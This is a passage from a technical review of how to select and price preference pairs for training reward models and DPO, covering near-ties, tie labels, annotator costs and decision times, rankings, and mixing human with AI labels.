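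Suppose a programme wants to know which response in a pair is better, and collects n independent labels on that pair alone. The estimated gap then has a standard error of about 1/√(n × p(1 − p)). For one-sided 95% confidence, the estimate must be 1.645 standard errors above zero, so

n = 1.645² / (gap² × p(1 − p)).

For a gap of 0.2, p is 0.55 and p(1 − p) is 0.2475, which gives 2.706 / (0.04 × 0.2475), or about 270 labels. For a gap of 1, the result is 2.706 / (1 × 0.197), or about 14 labels.

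| Reward gap | Annotators who prefer the better response | Labels needed to settle the pair | Labels for a 95% chance of settling it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | about 1,085 | about 4,340 |
| 0.2 | 55% | about 270 | about 1,090 |
| 0.5 | 62% | about 46 | about 184 |
| 1 | 73% | about 14 | about 55 |

The third column assumes that the estimate equals the true gap. In practice the estimate will fall short about half the time, and reaching the threshold 95% of the time takes four times as many labels. If the gap for the running question is 0.0027, settling it would take about 1.5 million labels, and a wrong choice would do almost no harm.

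The same 270 labels can be much more useful when spread over 270 different pairs. Suppose the two responses in each pair differ only in whether they cite sources, and citing sources adds 0.2 points. One label per pair would then show, with the same confidence, that annotators value citations, because every label measures the same weight. The reward model could use that weight to predict the winner of all 270 pairs and many others. If the feature differences are the same size, a label at a gap of 0.2 is about 26% more informative about that weight than one at a gap of 1. A near-tie can therefore be worth labelling once to learn about shared features, even when settling the pair would be a waste.

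### Small predicted margins in iterative DPO

The main experimental evidence for near-ties comes from Yang, Cui and colleagues' *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (Findings of EMNLP, 2024). They trained Llama 3 8B with DPO in rounds and chose which pairs to label using the margin that the current model predicted from its own DPO scores.

After initial training on 10,000 examples from UltraFeedback, the model wrote eight responses to each of 20,000 new prompts, giving 28 possible pairs per prompt. The researchers compared selecting by smallest margin, by largest margin and at random, both for picking one pair per prompt and for picking which prompts to keep. PairRM, an existing reward model, supplied all the labels.

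Choosing the smallest margins worked best in both cases, followed by random choice and then the largest margins. The researchers measured the win rate against GPT-4's responses on AlpacaEval 2, with both PairRM and GPT-4 as judges. One comparison suggests that the pairs with large margins made the model worse. Compared with training on all 20,000 pairs, the model did better when the researchers left out the 5,000 with the largest margins and worse when they left out the 5,000 with the smallest.

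In a longer experiment, the latest model generated new responses in each of three rounds, and PairRM labelled 5,000 pairs per round. The win rate rose every round when the pairs with the smallest margins were chosen, but with random pairs it rose for a round or two and then fell. Yang and colleagues also varied how they divided 30,000 prompts among the rounds, always choosing the pairs with the smallest margins. The win rates judged by GPT-4 were 13.5% with the largest round first, 13.1% with equal rounds and 12.1% with the largest round last. PairRM scored equal rounds slightly higher, so the case for using more of the prompts early is weak.

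These results are about gaps the model predicted, which may differ greatly from the gaps annotators would perceive. The model and PairRM agreed on the winner in 54% to 55% of pairs with the smallest margins and only 61% to 63% of those with the largest. Many pairs with a small predicted margin may therefore have had a clear winner the model had not yet learned to recognise.

Muldrew and colleagues argue that large predicted gaps are useful because the model is sometimes confidently wrong. Yang and colleagues found that their model disagreed with PairRM on nearly 40% of the pairs with the largest margins, but training on those pairs still gave the worst results. They suggest that the model overfitted to pairs on which it was confident. They also note that Muldrew and colleagues assumed a very small dataset and a model at the start of preference training.

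PairRM gives a pair the same label every time, even when it can barely separate the responses. People would often disagree on such pairs, which is the main practical objection to labelling near-ties, and the experiment doesn't test it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that simulated labels may have biased their findings.

### When difficult examples make training worse

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They trained models with DPO on half of a labelled dataset and measured the loss on each pair in the other half, repeating this with three different splits. They classed the pairs with the highest average loss as difficult. Difficulty was fairly stable, since models learned the pairs in a similar order even when the training data and random seeds changed.

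Training only on the easier half of UltraFeedback, in order from easy to hard, raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 15.1% to 27.1% for a 7B Mistral model and from 18.2% to 24.9% for Llama 3 8B.

The most difficult examples in this sense are not near-ties but pairs where the model scores the rejected response furthest above the chosen one. If the model scores both responses equally, the loss is −log(0.5), or about 0.69, and it is higher only if the rejected response scores above the chosen one. A programme therefore cannot identify the most difficult examples until it has the labels.

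To test whether these labels were wrong, Gao and colleagues reversed them on the hardest 40% of a dataset of about 7,000 pairs. Performance still dropped, and mixing in easier examples or changing the learning rate did not prevent this either. They conclude that label errors are not the main cause. But reversing labels helps only if most of them are wrong. If annotators chose at random, half the labels would be wrong both before and after the reversal, so the test does not rule out noisy labels on near-ties.

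Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, compared this method with DPO again and got mixed results. On a Llama 3 8B model without prior preference training, it raised the ordinary win rate from 16.8% to 30.4%, but the length-controlled rate fell from 9.4% to 8.9%. On the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 8B, the length-controlled rate was 3.3%, compared with 19.5% for DPO. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method tends to favour longer responses, which may explain the first result.

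In *Less is More*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025) separate near-ties from pairs in which a reward model scores the rejected response higher. They scored both responses in each labelled pair with the reward model Skywork and subtracted the rejected response's score from the preferred one's. They then trained Llama 3.2 3B with DPO on 2,000 pairs from different parts of the range of score differences. The table shows win rates judged by GPT-4. People labelled the first two datasets, and a language model rated the responses in UltraFeedback.

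| Training pairs | Reddit summaries | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.5% | 84.3% | 82.9% |
| Clear gap that agrees with the label | 66.3% | 82.3% | 91.2% |
| Gap near zero | 42.0% | 76.5% | 73.3% |
| Clear gap that contradicts the label | 22.0% | 69.8% | 25.8% |

Near-ties did 4.5 to 9.6 points worse than random pairs, and pairs with contradicted labels did 14.5 to 57 points worse. Those contradicted pairs may therefore account for much of the harm that Gao and colleagues attribute to difficulty. When Deng and colleagues measured the gap with a small DPO-trained model instead of Skywork, near-ties were still 3 to 6 points behind random pairs. But a clear gap by this measure did not always help. On Reddit summaries, pairs whose clear gap agreed with the label reached only 30.8%, well below random pairs.

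### Filtering labelled pairs saves no annotator time

These studies by Gao, Deng and Pang all start with labelled pairs and decide which to use for training. Deng and colleagues combined several estimates of the gap to choose 6,000 pairs, a tenth of UltraFeedback. Training Llama 3 8B on these pairs gave a length-controlled win rate of 19.5%, compared with 17.3% for the full dataset and 12.3% for 6,000 random pairs. Selecting pairs this way reduces computing time and improves the model, but a programme doing the same would already have paid for about 60,000 labels.

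A programme also can't apply the same filter before labelling, because it can predict the size of the gap but not whether the annotator will agree with the prediction. If it chose only pairs with a large predicted gap, it would get a mixture of the best and worst rows in the table above, in proportions that depend on how often people agreed with the reward model. The results for gaps near zero apply more directly, because a programme can identify those pairs without a label.

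### How much people agree on close pairs

When Meta collected human preferences for its Llama 2 models, released in 2023, annotators also rated how much better their preferred response was, on a four-point scale from "significantly better" to "negligibly better" or unsure. Meta's reward model for helpfulness scored the annotator's preferred response higher in about 81% of pairs in the top category and 55% in the bottom one. Labels on close pairs were therefore hard for the model to predict, but these figures don't show how often two people would agree.

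Under the Bradley-Terry model, if each annotator prefers the first response with probability p, two annotators choose the same response with probability p² + (1 − p)². They agree 50.5% of the time when the gap between the responses' scores is 0.2, 61% when it is 1 and 79% when it is 2. A second label on a near-tie will therefore contradict the first about half the time, even if both annotators are careful.

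In datasets with several annotators per pair, a split vote doesn't always mean the annotators were indifferent. Zhang and colleagues counted diverging pairs in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, excluding those on which every annotator reported a tie or only a slight preference. On the remaining pairs, annotators disagreed about the winner and at least one had a stronger preference.

A pair can have an average gap of zero because nobody sees a difference or because two groups want different things. Asking annotators how strong each preference is would help tell the two cases apart.

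### What happens when annotators cannot choose a tie

Most preference datasets force annotators to pick a winner. Liu and colleagues, whose paper on ties includes the running example, propose a version of the Bradley-Terry model that allows a third answer. Rao and Kupper introduced it in 1967. It has one extra parameter, θ, which is at least 1 and controls how often annotators see a tie:

P(first response wins) = 1 / (1 + θ × exp(−gap))

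P(second response wins) = 1 / (1 + θ × exp(gap))

P(tie) = (θ² − 1) × P(first response wins) × P(second response wins).

When θ is 1, ties never occur and the formulas reduce to the usual model. For two equally good responses, a third of annotators report a tie when θ is 2, and two-thirds do when θ is 5.

A tie label trains the reward model to bring the two scores together, with a strength equal to the difference between the two winning probabilities. If θ is 2 and the reward model predicts a gap of 2, a tie pushes the gap towards zero with a strength of 0.72. If the predicted gap is zero, a tie leaves it unchanged, while a forced choice under the usual model would push it in one direction or the other with a strength of 0.5.

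Liu and colleagues assume that annotators who see a tie choose at random when forced to pick. Half of the ties then count as wins for each response, which makes the responses look closer than they are. With θ at 5, a true gap of 1 appears as 0.58, and a gap of 4 appears as 3.08. The better response in each pair still comes out ahead, so the error matters most when a programme uses the size of the gap, as reinforcement learning does.

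The shrunken gaps are also inconsistent with each other. Suppose A truly leads B by 1 point and B truly leads C by 1 point. Adding the estimated gaps from those two comparisons puts A ahead of C by 1.17 points, but comparing A and C directly gives 1.30, so no set of scores fits all three comparisons exactly. Deng and colleagues derive a similar shrinkage from random label errors in general. They favour pairs with large margins partly because these pairs push the estimated weights back up.

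Random choices also waste labels. For two responses with nearly equal scores, the formulas imply that a label collected with a tie option gives 1.5 times as much Fisher information about the score gap as a forced choice when θ is 2, and three times as much when θ is 5. The benefit would be smaller if forced choices reflected a slight but real preference rather than chance.

The experiments on ties used no human tie labels, which Liu and colleagues describe as their main limitation. They instead used two language models to find ties among the more than 160,000 pairs in HH-RLHF. Llama 3 70B found 847 and Qwen2 72B found 3,553, so the number of ties depends heavily on the judge. They then trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with a version of DPO that accounts for ties. Its win rate against ordinary DPO rose with the share of ties in the training data, and was well above 50% when all the pairs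 were ties.

They also tried correcting for the shrinkage in the original dataset. It has no tie labels, so they assumed that θ was 5. Excluding ties and cases the judges refused to evaluate, the corrected model beat ordinary DPO in 56% of the comparisons judged by Llama and 54% of those judged by Qwen. Anyone collecting new labels could instead offer a tie option and estimate θ from the answers.

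### Which explanations researchers have tested

The best-tested explanation for the conflict is that the two sides measure different gaps. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, scored each pair by

size of the gap according to a reward model − size of the gap according to the language model.

The score is highest when the reward model rates one response much higher than the other but the language model barely distinguishes them. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B on the top 40% of their datasets, about 24,000 pairs. Selecting pairs by either a large reward-model gap or a small language-model gap beat random selection, and combining the two worked best. The combined rule beat random selection by 2.5 points for Llama and 6.2 for Gemma on AlpacaEval 2, and by 4.7 and 7.1 points, respectively, on Arena-Hard,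 which also uses an AI judge.

This makes the findings of Yang and colleagues compatible with those of Deng and colleagues. Pairs that are close under the language model can be useful, but pairs that are close under a good reward model are not. However, Huang and colleagues also used reward models in place of annotators, and they selected from pairs that already had labels. A programme with human annotators would need a reliable reward model before labelling to predict which differences people would find clear.

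Their rule also ignores which response each model prefers. In one example, the reward model favoured an incorrect answer by 6.2 points and the language model favoured the correct one by 5.5. Subtracting the sizes of these margins gives a low score of 0.7, so the rule avoids training on the reward model's mistake. It would give the same low score if the language model were wrong instead, and the programme would miss a useful correction.

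Whether a near-tie is worth labeling also depends on what the labels are for. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, selecting pairs with uncertain outcomes was about as good as selecting pairs with a clear gap for training reward models, but much worse for DPO. Zhao and Jun's rule, which selects pairs with no clear winner, also improved reward models trained on human labels. But the purpose of the labels cannot be the whole explanation, because Yang and colleagues used DPO and still got their best results from pairs with small predicted margins.

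Pang and colleagues tested whether near-ties need a different training method. They measured how close two responses were by the difference in their AI ratings, and found that DPO worked less well on closer pairs. They then trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on the clearer pairs, and afterward trained it to imitate the preferred response in the 7,387 closest pairs. Compared with ordinary DPO, this raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 9.4% to 14.4%, but lowered the win rate on Arena-Hard from 20.4% to 16.6%. When they used imitation for about half of the pairs, the AlpacaEval 2 win rate fell to 3.8%.

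The improvement doesn't show that near-ties are worth labelling. If both responses are about equally good, imitating either one should help about as much, so a programme would not need an annotator to choose between them. Imitating a randomly chosen response from each near-tie would test this.

Model size could explain some of the difference between studies. Gao and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 models on pairs ordered from easiest to hardest. Performance peaked after the easiest 64% of pairs for a 3-billion-parameter model and after 81% for a 14-billion-parameter model. They concluded that larger models can learn from harder examples. The quality of the candidate responses also matters, since the clear-gap rule in *ActiveUltraFeedback* lost most of its advantage when only the largest models wrote the responses. Yang and colleagues took all their responses from one model, so a trial with responses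 from many models could show whether small predicted margins still work best.

The effect of human label noise on near-ties is largely untested. Deng and colleagues used human labels but did not compare training on one person's answer per pair with training on several people's. In a direct test, five people would label the same set of near-ties, with a tie option. One model would be trained on a single answer per pair and another on all five. If the second model did much better, noise would explain much of the harm from near-ties. If both did badly, the small difference between the responses would be the more likely cause, and extra annotators would not help.

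## What a comparison costs annotators and labelling programmes

Nearly all the experiments so far count every label as one unit of the annotation budget. But labelling programmes pay for annotators' time, and some comparisons take much longer than others. A selection rule that halves the number of labels saves no annotation time if the pairs it picks take twice as long to judge.

### Published prices and times

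*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes its labelling programme in unusual detail. The team built reward models from a pool of 40 million pairs, a small part of which people checked by hand. It had fewer than 20 trained annotators, who could use search engines and language models but had to make the final judgement themselves. Each pair took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes and cost an estimated $0.10 to $0.70. The annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, which comes to roughly 100,000 labels. Some of the researchers labelled pairs without pay, so a programme that paid everyone might spend more.

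Long responses take more time to compare. CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, asked annotators to compare two long answers to a demanding question about a source document. Simply choosing between the two took 419 seconds on average, or about seven minutes. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), 21 people took about 57 seconds per categorical judgement, not counting pauses of more than 30 seconds. At these rates, 10,000 judgements would take about 1,160 hours in the first study and 160 in the second.

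Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, assume a price of $1.30 per human-labelled pair, which they calculated by dividing the reported crowdworker costs of a 2022 project by its number of samples. That project involved provoking harmful responses from a model, which is different work from comparing two finished answers, so $1.30 is only a rough guide to current prices. Judging one short text is much cheaper. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) reports a cost of $416 for hate-speech labels on 5,000 TikTok comments, or about 8 cents per comment.

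None of these figures is a price for specialist work. If a doctor or lawyer earned $100 an hour, a comparison would cost about $1.60 if it took 57 seconds and $11.60 if it took 419 seconds, before any fees. At $15 an hour, the same comparisons would cost $0.24 and $1.75.

### Information per dollar

Suppose a near-tie costs $3 to label because annotators deliberate over it, while a pair with a gap of 2 points costs $1. The near-tie gives a Fisher information of 0.25 about its gap, or 0.083 per dollar. The clearer pair gives less information in total, 0.105, but more per dollar, so it is the better purchase. This is true whenever the near-tie costs more than about 2.4 times as much as the clearer pair. If the clearer pair had a gap of 4 points, the near-tie would have to cost about 14 times as much.

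Whether real prices differ that much depends on how long people hesitate. Psychologists often describe such decisions with the drift-diffusion model, in which noisy evidence builds up until it reaches one of two boundaries. *ResponseRank* (2025) explains that a stronger preference makes the evidence build up faster, so the answer comes sooner. According to *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026), the model reduces to the Bradley-Terry model if we ignore how long the choice took.

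*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses a version in which the evidence drifts at a rate equal to the reward gap and the boundaries are at −0.5 and 0.5. The mean decision time is then

(2p − 1) / (2 × gap),

where p is the chance of choosing the better response. As the gap shrinks to zero, this approaches 0.25. At a gap of 2 it is 0.19, so by this model a near-tie takes only about 1.3 times as long to decide as a pair with a gap of 2, well short of the 2.4 times needed to reverse the ranking.

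Reading time narrows the difference further. If annotators read each pair for 40 seconds and take another 20 seconds to decide a near-tie, they would need about 15 seconds to decide the clearer pair. The near-tie then takes 9% longer in total and still gives more than twice as much information per minute. The assumed prices of $3 and $1 therefore need another explanation, such as extra fact-checking or a second reviewer for close calls.

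The thirtyfold range of annotation times in the Skywork programme probably reflects length and checking more than how close the responses were in quality. Its rules required annotators to check factual claims with a search engine and to test code by running it. If one program works and the other fails, the reward gap is clear, but an annotator may need several minutes to discover it. A programme should therefore estimate annotation time and reward gap separately.

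Other fields have for some time considered both information and labelling effort when selecting data. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026), a review of methods for marking objects in images, describes CEREALS, a 2018 method that weighs how informative a region is against the estimated effort of labelling it. The review also warns about guessing that effort, because in one study of human annotators, rounds with four corrective clicks took less time than rounds with three.

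### Using the time as a second signal

The same model suggests that recording decision times can make labels on easy pairs more useful. Almost everyone picks the better response whether the gap is 3 points or 5, so choices alone hardly separate them, but decision times still differ. Rearranging the formula above gives the gap as (2p − 1) divided by twice the mean decision time, which is why *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* describes choices and times together as a linear signal about the reward.

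If the model holds exactly, the Fisher information from one choice and its decision time together equals the mean decision time.

| Reward gap | Decision time, relative to a tie | Information from the choice alone | Information from the choice and the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 76% | 0.105 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 48% | 0.018 | 0.12 |

Recording decision time adds no information when two responses are exactly tied, but at a gap of 4 it makes the label almost seven times as informative. Every pair also gives the same information per second of decision time, so near-ties lose their advantage if annotators read quickly and the programme records times precisely.

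Response times could also distinguish indifference from disagreement. Suppose half of annotators prefer the short answer about necklaces by 4 points and the other half prefer the long one by 4 points. The votes would split 50/50, just as if every annotator were indifferent, but each decision would take about half as long. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* builds on this idea by giving each annotator their own rate of drift.

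Annotators spend most of the recorded time reading. If total times have a standard deviation of 15 seconds across annotators, averaging 36 of them still leaves a standard error of 2.5 seconds, half the difference between the near-tie and the clearer pair in the example above. Few programmes would collect 36 labels on one pair. Predicting reading time from length would help, and so would comparing each annotator only with their own usual speed. The data take almost no effort to collect, because the interface can log them in the background, as it did for *PERSONAJUDGE*.

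Asking for more than a choice can also add little time once someone has read both responses. Annotators in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) also put a value on how much they preferred the response they chose. They reported that this made each comparison take 6% to 10% longer. Models trained on these values predicted held-out values with 56% less squared error than models trained on choices alone. The test favours the models trained on values, since only they were trained on the scale used to measure error, but it does show that the values contain more than noise.

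CH-Wang and colleagues had annotators mark the passages they liked or disliked and give reasons, which took 455 seconds per pair instead of 419. A language model then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, and each rewrite formed a new preference pair with the version before it. Four people compared answers from the trained models. The model trained on the rewrites had an Elo rating of 1,634, against 1,465 for the one trained on ordinary comparisons, which corresponds to winning about 73% of the time. The margin is uncertain because people made only 263 comparisons. The number of pairs mattered little, since the rating was still 1,620 when the researchers cut the 1,303 rewritten pairs to 277 to match the number of ordinary comparisons.

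Spoken explanations are much more expensive. In *PERSONAJUDGE*, they added about five minutes to a judgement that took less than one.

### Ranking several responses at once

An annotator who ranks four responses gives a result for all six possible pairs after reading each response once, while six separate comparisons would take 12 readings. OpenAI asked annotators to rank between four and nine responses to each prompt for InstructGPT (2022). Ranking nine responses gives results for 36 pairs from nine readings, while comparing each pair separately would take 72.

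Ranking four responses gives six pairs, but these contain less information than six independent labels. Once an annotator has put A above B and B above C, the result for A and C is fixed. Four responses have 24 possible orders, so a ranking carries at most log₂(24), or about 4.6 bits, while six independent choices could carry 6 bits.

The Plackett-Luce model, the usual extension of the Bradley-Terry model to rankings, gives a more exact comparison. It assumes that the annotator picks the best response, then the best of the rest, and so on. When all four scores are equal, one ranking provides as much Fisher information about the gaps between them as 3.8 independent labels spread over the same pairs. A programme that counts the ranking as six independent labels will overestimate the precision of its scores.

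The InstructGPT team found that this dependence also affected training. When they shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass. Keeping all the pairs from one prompt in the same training step solved the problem. It also saved computation because the model then processed each response only once.

Ranking saves reading time but not decision time. If the prompt takes as long to read as one response, ranking four responses takes five readings and up to five decisions, while 3.8 separate comparisons take 11.5 readings and 3.8 decisions. Ranking therefore takes less time unless one decision takes more than about five times as long as reading a response. This calculation leaves out tiredness and memory, which could matter when each response runs to several pages.

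*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, notes that preference datasets can include rankings, ratings and written critiques, but that pairwise comparisons remain popular because they are simple and fit probabilistic models of choice. The Skywork programme collected pairs, as did CH-Wang and colleagues.

### Another label or another pair

A programme can use its next label on a pair that already has one or on a new pair. Xu, Parmar and colleagues (2026) prove a result in *COACT* about mixing clean and noisy labels that helps compare these options. In their formula, a label that is wrong with probability ε counts as (1 − 2ε)² of a clean label. The table applies this formula to three labels, assuming independent errors.

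| Chance that one label is wrong | Three pairs with one label each | One pair with a majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.92 clean labels | 0.89 clean labels |
| 25% | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| 40% | 0.12 | 0.09 |

New pairs are better than repeated labels in every row, and they bring more variety. Repeating a label also saves no reading time, because the second and third annotators have to read both responses from the beginning.

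Repeated labels are more useful for measuring disagreement, which requires them, and for test sets, where reliable labels matter more than in training data. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) describes a dataset built by collecting several labels per pair and discarding pairs whose average was close to zero, for example two votes of −1 and one of +1. The agreement score rose from 0.489 for the raw labels to more than 0.79 for the final data. Some of that rise was automatic, because removing pairs that people disagree on raises agreement across the rest. The programme also paid for every label on the discarded pairs.

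Repeating judgements costs much less with an AI judge than with human annotators, but it can still account for most of a dataset's cost. Banerjee and colleagues had a Qwen model judge each synthetic pair 32 times and took the majority vote. For helpfulness, an average of 91.9% of the votes on a pair matched its majority, so a single vote would have given the same label about 92% of the time. Judging accounted for $1,053 of the dataset's $1,068 cost. With one vote per pair, the same money would have paid for about 22 times as many pairs. More votes also cannot correct a consistent bias in the judge, such as favouring long answers.

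### Which annotator to ask

Specialists make fewer mistakes on difficult subjects but cost more. Suppose a general annotator is right 75% of the time and charges $0.50, while a specialist is right 95% of the time and charges $10. A majority vote of nine general annotators would also be right about 95% of the time, for $4.50.

A majority vote among general annotators works only if they make independent mistakes. If a medical answer is fluent but wrong, most people without training may prefer it. When each has a 40% chance of choosing the right answer, a majority of nine is right just 27% of the time, which is worse than asking one. Specialist labels are therefore most useful where general annotators are likely to make the same mistake. A small sample labelled by both groups would show where that happens.

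A method published by Yan and colleagues in 2011, which *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* describes, chooses the item and the annotator together. It looks for the lowest value of

η × (log-odds of the predicted label)² + expected error of the annotator on this item,

where η is a weight that the programme sets. The first term is small when the model is unsure of the answer, and the second is small when the annotator is reliable on that kind of item. The formula contains no prices, so a programme that pays specialists 20 times as much would need to add them.

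The way people express a preference can matter more than who they are. Banerjee and colleagues compared three sources of human data on helpfulness. In one, HelpSteer3, annotators compared responses from AI assistants under written guidelines, and results improved steadily with more data. Another, the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, infers preferences from Reddit scores, which cost nothing to collect. Training on it eventually left all three models in the study worse than before. Reddit users upvote jokes and comments that were visible early, as well as helpful answers, and their comments don't read like an assistant's responses, so the researchers could not separate the effect of the labels from that of the text.

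### Prompts, responses and rounds

In the same reading time, annotators can cover many prompts or compare more responses on fewer prompts. If a prompt is again as long as a response, 15 readings are enough to compare one pair on each of five prompts or rank four responses on each of three. The rankings provide about 11.5 labels' worth of information instead of five. They are a good choice if the responses to each prompt differ in several ways, but if a model writes nearly the same answer four times, the reward model will learn more from new prompts.

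In *Annotation-Efficient Language Model Alignment via Diverse and Representative Response Texts*, Jinnai and Honda (2025) generate many responses to each prompt and ask for labels on only a small subset that is both diverse and representative. Selecting only for diversity could pick a strange response that the model would almost never write again, and selecting only for representativeness could pick several versions of the usual answer. On three datasets, their method did better than the baselines with the same annotation budget. It chooses the subset from the text of the responses, so a programme can use it before it has any labels.

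Programmes that work in rounds must also decide how many labels to use early. Xu and colleagues trained models for four rounds, buying 300 labels for each. On school mathematics problems, Qwen3-4B improved from 88.4% to 93.4% after the first round and to 94.8% after the fourth, so the first quarter of the labels brought more than three-quarters of the gain. On physics problems, where the model started at 35.9%, the first round brought less than half of the gain. Equal rounds are therefore wasteful when a model is already close to its limit, and a programme can save money by checking the improvement after each round before paying for the next.

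### Human labels for some pairs and AI labels for others

AI labels are cheap enough that a programme could use them for most pairs and human annotators for the rest. Banerjee and colleagues spent about 1 cent per synthetic helpfulness pair and 2 cents per synthetic summary pair, including the cost of generating the responses. For $1,000, a programme could buy about 98,000 synthetic pairs, or 769 human-labelled pairs at the price they assumed.

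In one experiment, researchers trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on human preference data and on synthetic preference data, then had a separate AI model compare their responses with reference answers. Synthetic data brought most of its improvement within the first few hundred dollars and then levelled off. On helpfulness, two of the three models did better with human data, but only at $13,000. On summaries, human data never matched synthetic data. The two kinds of data differed in prompts and responses as well as labels, so the experiment compares whole datasets and not just annotators.

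The price of human labels affects how far apart the two options are. The pattern was the same at prices from $1.00 to $1.60 per pair. But at the Skywork programme's prices, the 10,000 human-labelled pairs that cost $13,000 in this experiment would cost between $1,000 and $7,000.

Mixing human and synthetic data, with 95% to 99% of a $13,000 budget spent on human data, was on average no better than using the best single source. For example, Llama 3.1 8B won 52% to 56% of summary comparisons with mixed data, 59% with human data and 72% with synthetic data. But the researchers mixed the data without choosing which pairs people should label, so a more selective mixture could still work.

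COACT is one attempt at a selective mixture. In each round, it divides the pairs as follows:

1. The model writes eight responses to every problem and counts how often each final answer appears.
2. A response with the most common answer becomes the preferred one, and a response with the least common answer becomes the rejected one.
3. Problems on which the model's answers vary most go to an outside judge, called the oracle.
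4. Some problems with consistent answers also go to the oracle if they look unlike problems the model has already solved correctly, because the model may be repeating the same mistake.
5. The model trains on the oracle's labels together with its own labels for the remaining consistent problems.

The fourth step found many labelling mistakes. By the last round, more than 82% of the consistent pairs it selected were mislabelled, compared with 70% to 75% when the researchers picked the least consistent pairs in that group.

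Llama 3 8B reached 43.6% accuracy on school mathematics with COACT, 39.4% with the best competing selection rule and 34.6% with random selection. Most of this advantage came from the extra AI-labelled data, not from how COACT chose pairs to send to the oracle. When Xu and colleagues removed the self-labelled pairs and the new problems the model had written, accuracy fell to 36.4%, below the competing rule. It also fell below the competing rule on their other two sets of problems.

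The oracle in this experiment was GPT-5, which was given the correct answers. No people took part, although the paper describes the experiment as human-AI collaboration. The method depends on counting identical final answers, so it would need a different measure of consistency for letters, summaries or advice.

The Skywork programme used human labels to guide AI judges. After each round, the researchers searched the unlabelled pool for up to eight pairs similar to each human-labelled pair that the reward model got wrong. For pairs it got right, they looked for fewer similar pairs the more confident it was. AI judges were then shown similar human-labelled examples and labelled the new pairs. On pairs with a fairly objective answer, these judges matched the original human labels 93% of the time, compared with 75% for AI judges without human guidance and 81% for people working without AI tools.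 The original annotators had used AI tools themselves, which probably made it easier for the AI judges to agree with them.

The researchers also plan a $50,000 budget in which a human label costs 50 cents, a guided AI label 5 cents and automatic filtering 1 cent per pair. They suggest buying 50,000 human labels and 500,000 guided AI labels, then filtering several million pairs. The two sets of labels cost $25,000 each, which uses the whole budget before any filtering. Filtering two million pairs would add $20,000.

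### Direct labels instead of comparisons

When a question has an answer that a person can look up or measure, a programme can pay for that answer instead of a comparison. Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Labels or Preferences?*, study this choice when two AI models have each predicted a value, such as how polite a message is. Asking an annotator which prediction is closer to the true value costs 1. Asking for the true value costs a larger amount, ρ, and also shows which prediction is closer.

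When the programme doesn't choose labels item by item, the best plan includes some comparisons if

ρ > (extra information from a true value) / (extra information from a comparison).

For example, if a true value adds 10 units of information beyond the two predictions and a comparison adds 2, comparisons are worth including when a true value costs more than five times as much as a comparison. Comparisons cannot replace true values entirely. In their theory, the error in the final estimate grows without limit as the share of true values approaches zero, because a comparison doesn't reveal when both predictions are wrong in the same direction.

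Dong and colleagues tested their method on 5,512 online requests that people had rated for politeness, with predictions from GPT-4o mini and a DeepSeek model. The method estimated how hedging words relate to politeness more precisely than buying only true values. However, the researchers calculated the comparisons from the human ratings instead of collecting them from annotators, so the comparisons contained no errors. They also assumed that a true value costs 20 to 200 times as much as a comparison, and they were estimating a statistical relationship, not training a reward model. In language model training, the closest equivalent to buying a true value would be paying someone to solve a mathematics problem or check a fact instead of asking which response looks better.

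### Why schedules cannot adapt after every label

Small batches keep an adaptive rule up to date but leave annotators idle between batches. At 2,500 labels a week, a team like Skywork's would complete a batch of 64 in about an hour, then wait while the developers checked the labels and prepared the next batch. Skywork's programme had eight main rounds in roughly nine months, so if the rounds were equally long, each lasted about five weeks and included around 12,000 human labels.

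To keep annotators busy, a programme has to choose new pairs before it can use the previous results. Suppose it sends out 2,500 pairs every Monday, receives the labels by Friday and needs two weeks to check them and retrain the reward model. The pairs for the second and third weeks will go out before the model has been trained on the first week's labels. The programme will therefore have committed to 7,500 labels before the first results can affect its choices, and many of those labels may repeat one another.

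Training annotators adds a fixed cost. In the hate-speech study, 31% of annotators' pay went on a short test and a pilot, and the platform's fee added a third to the total wage bill. A programme pays these costs again when it brings in new people or changes the task. An adaptive rule can force such changes without warning, for example by selecting mostly legal questions one week and mostly code the next. The programme would need new guidelines for each subject, and specialists hired for one batch might have nothing to do in the next.

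Setting a weekly quota for each subject and using the selection rule only to pick pairs within that quota would keep the workload steady. This would limit how closely the selection could follow the reward model's uncertainty, but the programme could book its specialists in advance.
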